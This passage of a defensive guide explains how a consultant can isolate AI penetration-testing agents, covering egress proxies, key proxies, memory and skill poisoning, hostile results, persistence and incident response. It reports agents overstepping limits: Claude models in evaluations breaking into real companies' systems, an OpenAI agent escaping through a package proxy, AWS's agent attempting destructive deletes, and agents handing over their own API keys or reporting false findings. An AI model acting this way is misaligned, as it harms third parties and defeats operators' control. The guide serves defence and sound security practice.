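| Repository: reading only | A disposable virtual machine | Read-only copy; no tools that run commands |
| Repository: building, testing or fuzzing | gVisor or a minimal virtual machine | No network; no writable shared folders; a new worker for each job |
| Website: ordinary web tests | The whole tool in its own virtual machine | No shared folders; no route to services on the host |
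| Network: port scans and crafted packets | A scanner in its own container, inside a virtual machine | Only the privileges that the scanner needs; no commands from the model |
| Live system that an adversary probably runs | A separate computer on its own network | No saved logins; no material from other jobs |
| Unknown program from any target | A separate disposable machine | No network; wipe it afterwards |
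| Any target, with a tool that needs privileged mode or the Docker socket | A virtual machine with its own copy of Docker, or a different tool | No access to the laptop's Docker service |

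## Limiting keys, client data and network reach

An attacker who takes over the worker can read every file and key inside it and connect to every system it can contact, even if they can't escape the sandbox. The consultant therefore has to limit what goes into the worker and which addresses it can reach.

### What an attacker can take without escaping

The worker doesn't need the model key, but Pasquini and colleagues could steal it from the worker in all eleven tools that leaked secrets in their audit.

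Target credentials are harder to keep from the agent, because it needs a password to log in. The consultant should so assume that a hostile site will obtain any password the agent holds, through the worker or a fake sign-in page.

The library's source code is public, but the client's product probably isn't. An agent tests a website better if it can also read the site's source, so a consultant will be tempted to supply it. But the worker has to contact the site, and an attacker who controls both the worker and the site can copy the source from one to the other. It is safer to review the source in one session, test the site in another, and carry over only a short list of things to try. Source folders also tend to contain passwords and keys, which Anthropic advises removing even from folders shared read-only.

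A new job's worker should not have access to findings from earlier jobs, but some tools expose them. RedAmon runs its worker and orchestrator in separate containers but gives both the same internal key. Its conversation store accepts that key without checking whose records the caller is requesting. Pasquini and colleagues could therefore read every user's past sessions from the worker, including target addresses and any passwords users typed into the chat.

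If the consultant connects the laptop to the client's private network, a virtual machine that shares the laptop's connection can usually reach that network too. An attacker who started with one test server might then reach the client's payroll system through the virtual machine.

Cloud credentials on a rented server are similarly exposed, because programs on the server can often request them from an internal address. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws in an Amazon development kit that could let attackers run commands in AI sandboxes and reach such credentials. A consultant who rents a server should block that address and give the server no cloud permissions.

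### What the model provider receives

With a hosted model, some client data leaves the sandbox even when nothing goes wrong. The harness sends the provider every prompt, including the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. If the client's site returns a customer's password, the provider receives it too.

*Your Autonomous Pentest Agent Might Be the Biggest Vulnerability in Your Network* (2026), an essay by a teacher of offensive security, points out that traditional testing firms are contractually required to destroy client data after a job. A consultant can't promise to destroy a copy that the model provider keeps. The essay also warns that findings might be used to train future models, but it names no provider that does this.

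Retention terms depend on the product and the contract, and a personal subscription may have different terms from a business account with the same company. Providers also revise them. Before asking for the client's consent, the consultant should save a dated copy of the terms for the exact account and find out:

- how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, and whether it keeps flagged ones longer
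- whether it trains models on them, and whether its staff may read them
- which countries it stores and processes them in
- whether it offers a contract under which it keeps nothing

AWS says in the guidance for its AI pentest tool that data is stored in the region where the request began, but that prompts and results may be processed outside it. A client whose contracts require all processing to stay in one country would need to know that.

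The sensitive facts about the library are that this client uses it and that it has an unpatched flaw. The code isn't confidential. The consultant can leave the client's name out of prompts and folder names without affecting the test, although the provider still receives the details of the flaw.

Uploads need checking separately from prompts. AWS (2026) warned users that an MCP server for its pentest tool kept scan inputs in a storage area with a predictable name, which another account could register. Version 0.2.0 fixes the software, but upgrading doesn't recover a name that someone else has already taken, so users have to confirm that the storage area belongs to them.

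A locally hosted model keeps the text on the consultant's own hardware and needs no connection to a provider. But the strongest downloadable models need far more memory than a laptop has, and smaller ones will probably miss more vulnerabilities. Renting a bigger machine hands the data to a hosting company instead. Local models may also be easier to hijack, judging by the Google DeepMind tests. A local model is therefore a poor choice for testing a hostile website. It is best suited to reading confidential code with the network off, where a hijacked agent can do little.

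### Key proxies, short-lived keys and test accounts

A key proxy is a small program outside the worker that holds the model key. The agent sends its request to the proxy without the key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. Claude Code's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting sends model requests to such a proxy. Some programs won't start without a key, so the agent can be given a fake one, which the proxy replaces with the real key. tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester* describes IronCurtain, a personal assistant by Niels Provos that works this way.

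An attacker on the worker can't copy the real key for later use but can still send requests through the proxy while the job lasts, so the key also needs a spending cap. The cap also limits the bill if a hostile site traps the agent in a loop, which could cost thousands of dollars an hour according to the essay on autonomous pentest agents. The consultant should check that reaching the cap stops requests, since some limits only trigger a warning. Another option is prepaid credit with automatic top-up turned off, so that requests stop when the credit runs out.

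Anthropic lists LiteLLM, the library that attackers poisoned in March, as one of the programs that can act as a key proxy. Any such proxy needs at least as much vetting as the pentest tool, because it holds the key that the setup is meant to protect.

Adding credentials for other services is more work because most of that traffic is encrypted. The proxy would have to decrypt each request, and the worker would have to trust the proxy's certificate. A consultant on a one-week job can usually avoid this by downloading what the agent needs beforehand.

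Each key should exist for one job and expire when the job ends. If the provider doesn't offer expiring keys, the consultant has to cancel the key by hand and should set a calendar reminder when creating it. A login to a personal Claude or ChatGPT subscription is a bad substitute because it usually has no separate cap for the job and may give access to unrelated conversations.

The client should create the target accounts just for the test, with invented personal data and passwords that work nowhere else. Two ordinary accounts are often enough, because they let the agent check whether one user can read the other's data. The client should provide an administrator account only if there is a specific reason to.

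### Why a rule on the model's commands is not enough

A tool may refuse any command that names a server outside the agreed scope. But the audit of the twelve tools showed that an attacker on the worker can run commands that bypass this check.

A more sophisticated check doesn't help. RedAmon has a second model judge each proposed action, and Pasquini and colleagues bypassed that check in the same way. Such a check can fail even without an attacker, because a harmless-looking command may start a script that makes its own connections.

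*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) traces the problem to guardrails that developers designed for chatbots, on the assumption that a person is supervising, the input comes from a trusted source and the model produces only text. A pentest agent violates all three assumptions in its first few minutes.

Checks on commands still help catch ordinary mistakes and give the operator a readable reason for a refusal. But a rule that has to hold after an attacker takes over must be enforced somewhere the attacker can't change it.

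### An egress proxy outside the worker

An egress proxy applies the rule to the traffic itself. The worker's only network connection leads to the proxy, which checks each request against a list of allowed destinations, then blocks and records any request for a destination not on the list. The proxy applies the same check whether the request came from the model, a script or an attacker. In the design by Pasquini and colleagues, the orchestrator stores the list and only the user can change it.

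The proxy must be the worker's only route out. Many guides set the `HTTP_PROXY` variable, but programs can ignore it. Anthropic notes that some do, including the standard web request function in Node.js by default. If the proxy is the only route, those connections fail instead of bypassing it.

DNS queries, which turn a site's name into a numerical address, need the same treatment because they can carry data out. Amazon had advertised a sandbox mode in its AgentCore service as completely isolated, but BeyondTrust (2026) found that it still allowed DNS queries. According to tl;dr sec, Amazon first decided to change the description instead of the product. BeyondTrust later added that Amazon had closed the route by 22 April. In a laptop setup, the proxy can look up the names, so the worker doesn't need DNS.

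A simple proxy also relies on the site name that the worker supplies and can't inspect the encrypted traffic, so with some large hosting services a program can name one site and reach another. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this. For a short test of a few small sites, an allowlist that excludes large shared hosting services is probably enough.

Port scans don't pass through a web proxy, so a firewall outside the worker must limit them to the agreed addresses and ports. The proxy can also have flaws, as the OpenAI agent's escape through a package proxy in July showed. PentesterLab concludes from that case that "capable agents will explore every path available to them".

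Even a perfect proxy has to allow traffic to the target, so a hostile target can receive any data in the worker. The proxy's allowlist protects outsiders and the rest of the client's network, but the only way to protect data from the target is to keep it out of the worker.

### How a researcher misdirected AWS's pentest tool

AWS Security Agent is an AI pentest tool that Amazon runs in its own cloud. Customers have to prove that they own a website before testing it, but the researcher Richard Fan got the tool to test sites he didn't own. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reported this on 29 July, though tl;dr sec had summarised the research by late March.

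Fan, who was operating the tool, manipulated DNS records to get around its ownership check. The tool relied on the domain name to identify its target, but whoever controls the DNS records can point the name to a different server between the check and the test. For the consultant, the risk is that someone else who controls the target's DNS uses the same method to send the agent to a stranger's server.

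Fan found four other flaws or unsafe behaviors, by tl;dr sec's count of five. He ran commands with full rights in the agent's sandbox, and from there reached the underlying server and its cloud credentials. The agent also copied users' passwords into its findings and sometimes chose destructive tests. Fan left one of the five out of his report because Amazon hadn't fixed it yet, which suggests Amazon had fixed the others.

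Neither IANS nor tl;dr sec quotes a reply from Amazon. The closest thing to a reply is AWS's customer guidance, which doesn't mention Fan. According to the guidance, the network blocks requests to URLs that weren't agreed, and AWS ends a customer's tests if it detects abuse. The network block is the right kind of control, but it doesn't help if the tool has already accepted the wrong site as an agreed target.

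The guidance also says the agent is instructed to use low-impact tests, such as reading a database's version instead of deleting a table, but Fan saw it try to delete one. An egress rule wouldn't have prevented that, because the database was in scope. The client can limit such damage by providing a test copy of the product, which AWS also recommends, and a database account that can't delete tables.

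IANS advises operators to reconfirm ownership before every target and action, and to stop if DNS changes or a redirect leads the agent elsewhere. A consultant with one client can do this more simply by fixing each permitted hostname to an IP address the client has confirmed.

### Test agents that reached real companies

An agent can leave its scope with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

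Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), one model got into a production database, one published the malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, and one scanned about 9,000 targets.

Anthropic found those three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one incident in 47,000 tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

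The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is normal for such tests, so a released model might have refused some of these actions. The risk also remains without the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

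The consultant should therefore test the network from inside the worker before every job, rather than rely on the prompt's description of it. They should also read the proxy's log each day, because Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January case.

### Who may be liable

The consultant is most likely to face a claim, because they chose the tool and started it. The client can give permission only for systems it controls, so the contract is no defence against a claim from a third party whose server the agent attacked. Under AWS's guidance, customers are responsible for having authorisation for every system their tests may affect. IANS adds that the harmful traffic may appear to come from the customer's cloud account.

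A client that supplied a wrong address could share the liability, as could a vendor whose scope control failed, though open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage. Anthropic's incidents show how hard liability can be to assign. A partner company had built the tests, Anthropic's models caused the damage, and Anthropic notified the victims.

Criminal law varies by country and often depends on what the person knew or intended, so an honest mistake is easier to defend than a test that continued after traffic to a third party had been logged. In a civil claim, a court may ask whether the consultant took reasonable precautions, and a saved copy of the egress rules would be useful evidence. Before the test, the contract should specify who pays for damage to third parties and who informs them. The consultant should also ask their insurer in writing whether the policy covers an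 autonomous agent, and get legal advice if the answer is unclear.

### Configuring the consultant's laptop

All names, addresses, periods and amounts here are illustrative. The consultant creates two disposable virtual machines. The work machine runs Claude Code, and its only network connection is to the gateway machine. The gateway runs the egress proxy and the key proxy, and its firewall accepts connections from the work machine only on the two proxies' ports. The consultant keeps the laptop's own connection to the client's private network off.

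For the live test, the client has approved a test copy of its shop and the matching sign-in service. With Squid, a free proxy program, the gateway's rules could look like this:

```
http_port 10.10.0.1:3128
acl worker src 10.10.0.2
acl scope dstdomain -n shop-test.example.com login-test.example.com
acl web port 443
http_access allow worker scope web
http_access deny all
```

The `-n` option stops Squid from accepting a bare numerical address because a DNS record links it to a permitted name. Two lines in the gateway's `/etc/hosts` file then tie the names to the addresses that the client confirmed:

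```
203.0.113.10 shop-test.example.com
203.0.113.11 login-test.example.com
```

The key proxy has its own port and forwards requests only to the model provider. It should replace any key in an incoming request with the consultant's key, so that an attacker can't use the connection to send data to their own account. Claude Code's other connections, such as its checks for updates, will fail during the job.

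| | Reading the library | Running the library | Testing the live site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files inside | Cleaned library, read-only | The same, plus its dependencies | A page listing the scope and test plan |
| Addresses allowed | Key proxy | None | Key proxy, test shop, sign-in service |
| Keys inside | None | None | Passwords for two test accounts |
| Model key on the gateway | $50 cap | Not needed | $100 cap |
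| Expiry | End of day 2 | Nothing to expire | End of day 5 |

In the middle column, the consultant runs the commands by hand in the container without a network and copies the output into the read-only session.

Before the live test, these commands on the work machine should all fail:

```sh
curl --noproxy '*' --max-time 5 https://1.1.1.1
curl --proxy http://10.10.0.1:3128 --max-time 5 https://example.org
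getent hosts example.org
```

Three tests should fail: connecting without going through the proxy, asking the proxy for a site outside the scope, and looking up a name. The consultant should then request the test shop through the proxy, which should succeed. If it doesn't, the three failures may only mean that the network is down.

To compare the possible losses, suppose the laptop holds files from 12 earlier clients and a leak costs $20,000 for each client affected, including the current one. Also suppose the consultant's everyday model key has a monthly limit of $1,000, and the consultant would notice its theft after two months. The first row has no sandbox, and the other rows assume that nothing escapes the sandbox.

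| Choice | What the attacker could take | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool runs under the everyday account | 13 clients' files; everyday key | $262,000 |
| Disposable machine with the everyday key and open internet | One client's files; everyday key | $22,000 |
| Live test as configured above | One client's findings; capped use of the model | $20,100 |
| Reading the library as configured above | Capped use of the model | $50 |
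| Running the library as configured above | Nothing that can leave the container | $0 |

Nearly all the savings come from keeping earlier clients' files off the machine. The capped key and the egress rules save only another $1,900 on the live test, but the table doesn't count harm to third parties. With open internet access, an attacker could use the consultant's connection to attack thousands of other systems, and that loss has no obvious upper limit.

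## Handling results and cleaning up after a run

Results have to leave the isolated machine, so they can carry an attack past the barriers around it. An attacker who controlled the worker for a few minutes could have written or changed any file there. The consultant may then open those files on their everyday laptop, send some to the client and give others to another agent. Pasquini and Bazyli therefore tell operators to treat everything the worker produces as malicious.

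### What hostile results can do

The riskiest result is a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates a vulnerability, because someone is meant to run it. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker could add malicious code to the program and wait for the operator to run it on the host. The addition is easy to miss because people expect a proof of concept to contain exploit code.

| Result | What a hostile version could do |
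| --- | --- |
| Report | Hide real flaws, invent others, or give instructions to an agent that summarises it |
| Log | Use control characters to change what a terminal displays |
| Proof of concept | Run the attacker's code on the machine of whoever tests it |
| Patch | Fix one flaw and add another, which the client then builds into its product |
| Saved memory or skill | Mislead the agent during a later job |

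The software that processes results is also exposed. If a script puts text from the worker into a shell command or a database query without escaping it, the text can run as code. A consultant who writes a quick script to format findings for the client could easily make this mistake.

### Persistence through code and settings

Persistence is an attacker's ability to keep control after a session ends or the operator rebuilds a container. In their June 2026 audit, Pasquini and colleagues achieved what they call "hard persistence" in ten of the twelve tools, all except Strix and Artemis, by altering the tool's code or settings or by planting code on the orchestrator or the host. The altered code then runs whenever the tool loads it, regardless of what the model does.

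RedAmon's shared source code, for example, includes the code for its MCP servers. If an attacker on the worker changes a file there, the next worker loads it, and the attacker regains control before the model makes its first tool call, without having to escape to the host.

Rebuilding a container deletes the files stored inside it, but not data in shared host folders, Docker volumes or external databases. Ten tools failed the audit even though it assumed that operators reset the worker after every job.

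Criminals also use settings files for persistence. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) describes a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). A group that Google links to North Korea broke into cryptocurrency companies and changed Claude Code's settings in their internal repositories, so that starting Claude Code there downloaded a backdoor.

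Malware can alter several files, so finding one doesn't mean the cleanup is finished. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, the Miasma worm added the same malware installer to seven settings files for coding agents, editors and package managers.

### Persistence through memories and skills

An attacker can also leave text that a later agent will read as its own memory or as a skill. Pasquini and colleagues call this "soft persistence". It is less certain to work because the agent has to load the text and then act on it. They found only this kind in Artemis and neither kind in Strix.

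They also demonstrated it on RedAmon. The worker could reach an internal service that creates skills, and it already had the key the service required. RedAmon saved the new skill in its database, enabled it by default and added its description to the prompt that sorts each of the user's requests. The database is outside the worker, so the skill survived restarts and rebuilds.

Deleting a malicious skill may not be enough. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a skill can write to the agent's instruction files or settings, and those changes remain after the skill is gone.

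New skills are rare enough that a person can read each one and should check for anything its description leaves out. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found hidden features in 115 of 157 confirmed malicious skills, and some skills contained instructions for the agent to suppress security warnings.

### Why memory has no reliable automatic check

An agent may save hundreds of memories during a job, too many for a person to approve. An automatic filter has to accept or reject each one when the agent saves it, but any harm may appear only later.

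*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of poisoned memory. Checks made when a record was saved stopped many openly false records, but were much less effective when the attacker spread the lie over several records. In one example, the first record mentions two deployment environments, the next describes the new one as faster, and the last gives its address, which belongs to the attacker. The checks were also weak against instructions that take effect only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. A filter strict enough to block such records would also block useful ones.

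Without defences, the models gave the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of cases. A real pentest might give a lower figure, because the researchers selected cases that an agent could plausibly save. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) likewise attributes an earlier attack's reported success rate of over 95% largely to idealised settings.

Some defences do well until the attacker adapts. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), attacks planted false memories in Kimi-K2.6 only 6.2% of the time when it had a hardened prompt, but an adapted attack succeeded 64.6% of the time. Detectors that read a model's internal activity did better, ranking a poisoned document as more suspicious than a clean one over 95% of the time. But customers of a hosted model usually can't see its internal activity, and even a good detector raises many false alarms when few documents are poisoned.

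Sharing little memory between jobs limits the damage an attack can do, but the agent then has to relearn things. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

Starting the library audit with an empty memory might mean repeating an hour of work. A firm that tests the same product every month would repeat more. It could keep a short file of facts for that client, such as how to build the product, as long as a person writes it. Nothing should pass from one client to another, which also protects confidentiality.

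### Closing the job

1. **Export the results through one narrow channel.** The consultant should take only plain text, including the source code of any proof of concept, and leave behind compiled programs, archives and office documents. The container from the isolation step deletes itself when it stops, so this has to come first:

```sh
mkdir -p inbox
docker exec worker cat /work/finding-1.md \
  | head -c 1000000 > inbox/finding-1.md
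cat -v inbox/finding-1.md | less
```

The consultant chooses the file's name and destination, and the copy stops at 1 MB. The last command displays control characters as ordinary text, so the terminal doesn't act on them.

2. **Open them in isolation.** A disposable virtual machine with no network or saved logins is suitable. If an agent helps to sort the findings, it should not be able to run commands. The consultant should write the client's report afresh instead of forwarding the tool's version.

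3. **Have a person review every new skill, script and patch.** The reviewer should reject anything they can't explain. A patch for one parsing bug has no obvious reason to change the build files or add a dependency.

4. **Destroy the worker.** This includes its virtual disk and any snapshots, because restoring a snapshot could bring the attacker back.

5. **Clear the shared state.** The consultant should delete the tool's volumes, databases, memories and saved logins, then reinstall the tool from the pinned version. `docker compose down` keeps named volumes unless the operator adds `--volumes`, and even then it leaves shared host folders alone.

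6. **Rotate the credentials.** From a clean machine, the consultant cancels the job's model key and any other tokens, and the client closes the test accounts or changes their passwords. Existing login sessions need ending too, since a new password doesn't always end them. Deleting a key from the worker doesn't stop anyone who copied it.

This last step is necessary even when nothing looks wrong. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed a decoy beside a vulnerable web application and tried to get eight agents to submit their own API keys as part of an attack. The decoy worked in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%).

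All nine thefts involved CAI or PentestAgent running DeepSeek models. The Claude models in three other tools, including Claude Code, recognised the trick and refused. Strix kept its key where the worker couldn't reach it, so its model could not have given the key away. The overall rate is rough because there were only three runs for each combination of agent and model. The theft looked like an ordinary step in the test, so an operator could easily have missed it.

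### Checking that a reported flaw is real

Agents report false findings even when nobody is deceiving them. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a proof of concept. When the researchers checked findings by hand, many were false positives. Some flaws were exploitable only in the test environment, and others did not make sense for the application.

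A program that prints "success" is weak evidence of a vulnerability. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined the success checks supplied with AI systems that validate vulnerabilities and found false positives in 7 of 19 control tests. A hostile target can deliberately cause more false positives.

To check a finding in the library, the consultant should:

1. Start a new worker with the untouched copy of the library, and confirm that the version and build settings match the client's. *Antiproof* (2026) has a separate agent check that the environment is realistic before any proof runs.
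2. Decide beforehand what would count as success. It should be something the proof of concept can't produce just by printing text, such as a crash inside the library that a debugger confirms.
3. Read the proof of concept, run it, and then run a similar harmless input as a control.
4. Fix the flaw and run the proof again, as the researchers in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* did for some findings. If it still reports success, either the fix is wrong or the proof is.
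5. Confirm that an attacker could reach the flaw through the client's product.

A second model can help review the results, but its agreement shouldn't be enough to confirm a finding. *ProtoArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that attack network protocols, requires independent corroboration for a success and doesn't let a language model's review overturn a failure on the measured test.

For a live site, the consultant can repeat the key request by hand from another machine and ask the client to find it in the server's logs. The client should also confirm that the flaw isn't in a decoy, since the attack tools examined in *Rouxii* (2026) had no explicit way to tell decoys from real services.

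### Looking for flaws that the target has hidden

Missing findings are harder to notice, because a short report may mean that the library has few flaws. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed how to make an agent miss real flaws without changing the vulnerable code. The method adds code that looks vulnerable but can never run, because it sits behind a condition that no input satisfies. Secret numbers let the defender prove this easily, but the agent doesn't have them, so it wastes time trying to reach the code.

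Across 33 open-source projects and five models, agents found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities within the same budget when the code contained decoys. Warning the agent about decoys helped only a little, and it still found 37.2% fewer than an agent given the same warning but no decoys. The decoys are meant as a defence against criminals, but they would hamper an honest auditor just as much.

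Agents can't test every flaw they suspect, because testing one cost about 11 times as much as suggesting it. In the runs the researchers analysed, agents abandoned 63% of the tests they started. The consultant should ask for a list of the suspected flaws that agents never tested or stopped testing, and have a person look at those in the most exposed code.

False reassurance can also hide a flaw. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions along with notes from a code analyser, some of them false. Notes claiming that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the supposed problem. When the models verified each note in a separate step, one recovered 12 points, but the gain for a second was smaller and not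 statistically significant.

Comments written by the library's author may have less influence than the notes, which came from an analysis tool. Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton in which hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models, although it used only 100 samples. They also cite a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which repeatedly refined, misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers.

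A second review with the comments removed, preferably by a different model, is a precaution that takes little effort. The consultant can also add a known bug to a copy of the library and see whether the tool finds it. Finding it doesn't prove the rest of the review was thorough, but missing an easy bug is a good reason to distrust the review. The client's report should list which parts of the library the tool did and didn't examine, and should not conclude that the library has no vulnerabilities.

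### Signs of compromise

Of the signs below, the tool's own interface might show only the first.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A skill or memory nobody meant to add | The tool's skill list or database | The agent saved it as part of the job |
| Programs that no tool call started | The worker's process list and raw logs | Background work by a scanner |
| Attempts to reach unlisted addresses | The egress proxy's log | Update checks or usage reports |
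| Model use when no session is running | The provider's usage page | Delayed billing records |
| Logins to a test account from an unknown address | The client's login records | The client's staff trying the account |
| Changed code, hooks or MCP settings | The tool's folders and volumes | An update |
| New startup items, scheduled tasks or SSH keys | The host | Newly installed software |

To detect changed files, the consultant can make a list of fingerprints before the job and keep it on another machine:

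```sh
find tool ~/.claude ~/.codex -type f \
  -exec sha256sum {} + | sort > before.txt
```

Running `diff` on file lists made before and after the run shows which files changed. Session histories will differ every time, but the tool's code, hooks and settings normally shouldn't. The comparison is unreliable if the attacker already controls the machine it runs on.

Signs of compromise on the host matter even when the tool looks clean. Focused Hunts' *Tampered Claude Code Extension in the Cursor Marketplace Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes an attack on 29 October, when Cursor's extension store offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The tampered copy planted a login key and startup scripts, and the scripts remained after the extension was removed. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses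 the same attack. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, advises organisations that find the affected version, 2.1.313, to call in incident responders.

### Responding to a suspected compromise

The first four steps follow the sequence for stopping a live test, with some additions.

1. **Disconnect the worker but leave it running.** If it is a virtual machine, pause it and take a snapshot that includes its memory. Stopping a container with temporary storage destroys the evidence.
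2. **Copy the outside records.** These include the proxy's log, the provider's usage records and the fingerprint lists.
3. **Tell the client.** If the worker held the client's data or passwords, or could reach its systems, the consultant should call the same day, without waiting to learn how far the attacker got. A hostile program in the library also justifies an immediate call, even if it stole nothing from the consultant, because the client may already be running it.
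4. **Cancel the credentials from another device.** If the attacker may have reached the host, this includes every login saved on the laptop.
5. **Work out how far the attacker got.** Changes to the orchestrator's files or the host mean that deleting the worker isn't enough. The consultant should then wipe the laptop and reinstall it, and warn earlier clients whose files were on it.
6. **Rebuild from known copies and repeat the affected work.** Any finding from a compromised session needs checking again, and so does any part of the target that the tool reported as safe.

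The contract or the law may set a shorter deadline for telling the client. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a consultant who handles personal data on a client's behalf must report a breach to the client without undue delay. The client must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The first call can be short and cover what happened, which data and accounts may be affected, what the consultant has shut off, and when the client will hear more.
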